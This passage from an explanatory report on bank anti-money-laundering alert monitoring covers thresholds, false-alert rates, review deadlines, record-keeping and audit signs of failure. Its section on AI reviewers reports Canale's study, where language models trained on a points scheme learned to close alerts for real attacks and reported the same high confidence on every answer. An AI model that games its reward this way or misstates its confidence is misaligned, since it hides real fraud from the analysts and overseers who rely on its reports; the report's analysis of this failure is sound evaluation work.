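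A threshold can also fail because the rule behind it measures the wrong thing. In an example from AUSTRAC, a bank raises an alert when a customer sends more than $5,000 at once, or $20,000 in 28 days, to a high-risk country. Twelve criminals with separate accounts stay below those limits for weeks, until two of them carelessly exceed them. The bank needs a rule that detects several customers paying the same recipient.

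### Measured rates of false alerts

The best recent figures from a working bank suggest a monitor can be much more accurate than either setting. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC in Singapore that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% of alerts from the bank's older rules.

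A monitor that picks out the strongest 100 cases from more than 20,000 ought to have few false alerts, but it will also miss some mules. About one in five known mules scored below OCBC's threshold of 0.8. That estimate covers only reviewed cases, so nobody knows how many mules were among the rest. The false alerts may also fall unevenly across customers, because age influenced the scores more than any other feature, and older customers tended to score higher.

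Older systems are usually worse. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system of fixed rules and thresholds that found 78% of the truly suspicious alerts, but 82% of the alerts it escalated were false. Retail Banker International repeats a common estimate, not a measurement, that 95% of alerts from traditional systems are false. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Is Cutting Financial Risk Management Costs* reports a 2026 survey of financial firms in which 52% called false positives a highly significant challenge, while only 7% said so of regulatory pressure. A bank can't learn how accurate its own monitor is from these figures, so it has to measure that itself.

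### Setting a review time

A single time limit for all alerts is simple, but it gives a weak alert about a late invoice the same deadline as a strong one about an executive. The bank could instead give staff one working day to open any alert that scores 0.80 or more or names a senior manager, and five working days to open any other. Staff could then have ten working days after opening an alert to make a decision, unless a manager who isn't involved records a reason for more time. Under those limits, an analyst would have opened the alert about the chief operating officer on day 1.

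A strict internal time limit can create evidence against the bank whenever staff miss it, since American examiners ask whether a bank follows its own procedures. But a bank with no limit, or a limit of 90 days, has to defend every delay as reasonable after the event. A bank should therefore choose a limit that staff can meet in a busy month and treat a rising number of late reviews as a reason to hire. An alert that passes its limit should go to the substitute and a manager, and should never close automatically.

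### Letting software close alerts

Under Setting A, closing false alerts takes nearly 500 hours a month, so giving that work to an AI reviewer is attractive. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company network with 26 kinds of attack and let language models close any alerts they judged harmless. The models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31–44%), leaving analysts no alerts for those attacks.

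Limiting in advance what the model could close worked much better. In Canale's complete system, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when its reported confidence was high. Over three simulated networks, the system detected 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and the model lost none of the other 25. On three new networks, the model lost four.

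These were security alerts in a simulation, and one reason for the good result may not apply to a bank. The model closed some alerts about real attacks, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. A fraud by a careful executive might raise only one alert.

The way a developer trains the reviewer matters too. In one of Canale's experiments, a small model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a true one. It earned 0.5 for sending a true alert to review and nothing for sending a false one. If the chance that an alert is true is p, the expected points are:

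Close: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Send to review: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore earns more points whenever p, its chance of being true, is below 0.4, so a model trained to maximize points should learn to close an alert with a 39% chance of being true. Canale suggests that this scoring may be why the model closed 43–86% of real attacks of unfamiliar types after the extra training, compared with 36% before. The same models reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a rule that let them close alerts only at that confidence would not have prevented any closures. A bank that buys an AI reviewer should ask the vendor what it rewarded in training.

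Checking a random sample of closed alerts is a weak test because so few of them are true alerts. In the earlier example, the AI reviewer closed about 4,750 alerts, nine of them wrongly, so a manager who checked 500 closures would expect to find about one error and would quite often find none. Giving the reviewer 100 old alerts that turned out to be right is a stronger test. If it tends to close a tenth of true alerts, it will close about ten of these.

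American regulators are encouraging banks to use AI but have said little about when it may close alerts. FinCEN's proposed rule would count effective use of AI in a bank's favour. It would take effect 12 months after the final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In its fact sheet, FinCEN sets no conditions for automated closing and shares the industry's doubts about applying the usual principles for testing financial models to this work. For now, the FFIEC still expects banks to have their monitoring systems independently validated.

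The cautious choice is to let the software rank alerts and explain its scores, as OCBC does, and leave the decisions to people. A bank that wants to go further could list the kinds of alert the software may close, such as duplicates. It could keep every alert about an employee off that list until it has tested the software on enough old cases.

### Recording what happened

The bank must be able to reconstruct, perhaps three years later, what anyone could have known on a given day. For each alert, the log should contain the score, the monitor's version and threshold at the time, and copies of the documents the monitor used. It should also record who opened the alert and when, what they concluded, and why the bank reported the matter or closed it. The software can record most of this automatically, but only the analyst can supply the reasons. In *Shah*, HSBC's reporting officer had failed to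 write down the reasons.

Explaining the 999 false alerts under Setting A would take 83 hours a month at five minutes each. In the United States, a bank need not record a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. If it does, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators accept that "a short, concise statement" will usually be enough, with more for complex investigations. They published that answer after a Treasury official had acknowledged banks' complaints about "increasingly onerous" documentation, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

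It is still worth writing one specific sentence when closing an alert. For example, "Company register gives the owner's date of birth; not our employee" explains why a reasonable person stopped suspecting, whereas someone could write "Reviewed, no concerns" without reading the alert.

A bank has stronger reasons to keep its monitor's scores than to discard them. According to FFIEC, an American bank that files a report must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to the authorities on request, without a court order. A score that helped the analyst decide is probably one of those documents. The bank also needs old scores to check whether its monitor is well calibrated, and deleting them selectively would look much worse than a high score. Some lawyers would still rather not keep scores, because an opposing lawyer can show a jury that the bank's own system gave the fraud 0.83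 on day 0, and few jurors will know what that number means.

Storing an alert's score with its track record, for instance that 41 of the last 50 alerts between 0.80 and 0.90 proved correct, helps a reader three years later see that the alert deserved attention but could have been wrong. The bank should keep false alerts about its own staff for less time and limit who can read them, because an employee shouldn't lose a promotion over an old alert that an analyst had disproved.

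Haynes Boone's *AML Remediation and Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) advises banks to involve lawyers from the start when repairing failures in their anti-money-laundering programmes. That may keep legal advice about the repairs confidential. But sending every alert through the legal department wouldn't make the alerts themselves confidential, because privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts.

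The bank should keep the alert and its decision on whether to submit a suspicious activity report in separate files. According to Morrison Foerster, American regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may share the facts behind a report, but not the existence of one. Keeping the alert and the decision in the same file makes it harder to share the facts without revealing whether a report exists.

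### Wording the alert

An alert to the first analyst could read, "The chief operating officer is defrauding the bank," or it could read, "Six invoices from this supplier carry a phone number that the chief operating officer uses. Score: 0.83. Not checked: who owns the supplier." The second version gives her a fact she can check rather than a conclusion to agree or disagree with. The bank would also much rather produce that version in court if the officer turns out to be innocent. The accusation will get her attention faster, and she might pass over the factual version if she has 50 alerts to read, but a high score can put the alert at the top of her queue however it is worded.

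OCBC's system follows a similar rule. A language model writes the explanation for each alert, under instructions to keep a factual tone, avoid speculation and cite only evidence that contributed to the score. Zhang and colleagues found that models still made mistakes, occasionally overstating a piece of evidence's contribution by a factor of ten. So the alert should link each statement to a document the analyst can open. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes another useful feature, a field for "unknowns", where the model can list missing information instead of inventing it.

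If the invoices would make a reasonable person suspicious, the bank has reason to suspect a problem even if it calls the alert a "data variance". That label might also suggest that someone was trying to hide the problem.

### How failures appear in the records

The American broker Canaccord Genuity admitted to many of these failures in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). Until late 2021, four employees, all with other duties, were supposed to review more than 100 automated reports on possible market manipulation. Some reports went unread for months and others for up to four years. One employee stopped reading a daily report of more than 50 pages because it was too long and nobody had explained what to look for. Another filtered a report to show only trades that exceeded a million shares and made up over half of the day's volume in that security, and conceded that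 the aim was to "manage" the workload.

When a regulator asked for proof of the reviews, an employee falsified nearly 400 documents. Outside auditors had tested the programme every year without noticing the problems in these reports. An auditor should therefore compare signed review forms with the computer's record of who opened which file, which is harder to fake. A simpler clue was that many of the reports had not led to a single escalation for several years, but neither the compliance officer nor the head of trading compliance asked why.

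| Failure | What an auditor would find | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | The oldest unopened alert gets older every month | A temporary surge, if managers added staff |
| Approval without review | Decisions seconds after opening, with the documents unopened | Duplicates of an alert the analyst had already checked |
| Threshold raised to avoid an awkward alert | A change soon after an alert about a senior person, without a test | A planned change that earlier tests supported |
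| Alert sent to its subject | The same name in the alert and in the access log | The alert contained only an account number |
| Report filed on every alert | Almost no closed alerts, and nearly identical reports | A very accurate monitor |

When the bank changes a threshold, the auditor can apply the new setting to the previous three months of alerts and see which would disappear. If the bank raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 a week after the alert about the chief operating officer, and that alert was one of only a few to disappear, the bank would need a very good explanation for the timing. FFIEC expects such changes to generally require approval from the compliance officer or senior management, and it expects the bank to be able to explain its thresholds. Because the chief operating officer is part of senior management, the bank should also bar anyone named in a recent alert from approving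 a change.

Under Setting A, a bank that reported every alert would send the authorities 1,017 reports a month, 999 of them about innocent matters. A bank might still see this as the safest policy, especially in the United States, where the safe harbor protects it from being sued. But the Treasury wants to "de-prioritize low-value activity", as an official put it when FinCEN (2025) announced the joint answers. Reporting every alert would also weaken the bank's argument that its 30 days begin only when a person has judged the matter suspicious.

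An auditor should also look for known faults that nobody fixed. UBS Financial Services told FinCEN in 2018 that it would soon repair weaknesses in its automated monitoring of foreign currency transfers. It didn't, and then failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 transfers worth over $10 billion. It received a $125 million penalty in August 2026. Under AUSTRAC's guidance, a bank that repairs a monitor should also review the transactions that the fault affected. The repair may therefore produce a large batch of alerts about old transactions, and the bank will need people to read them.
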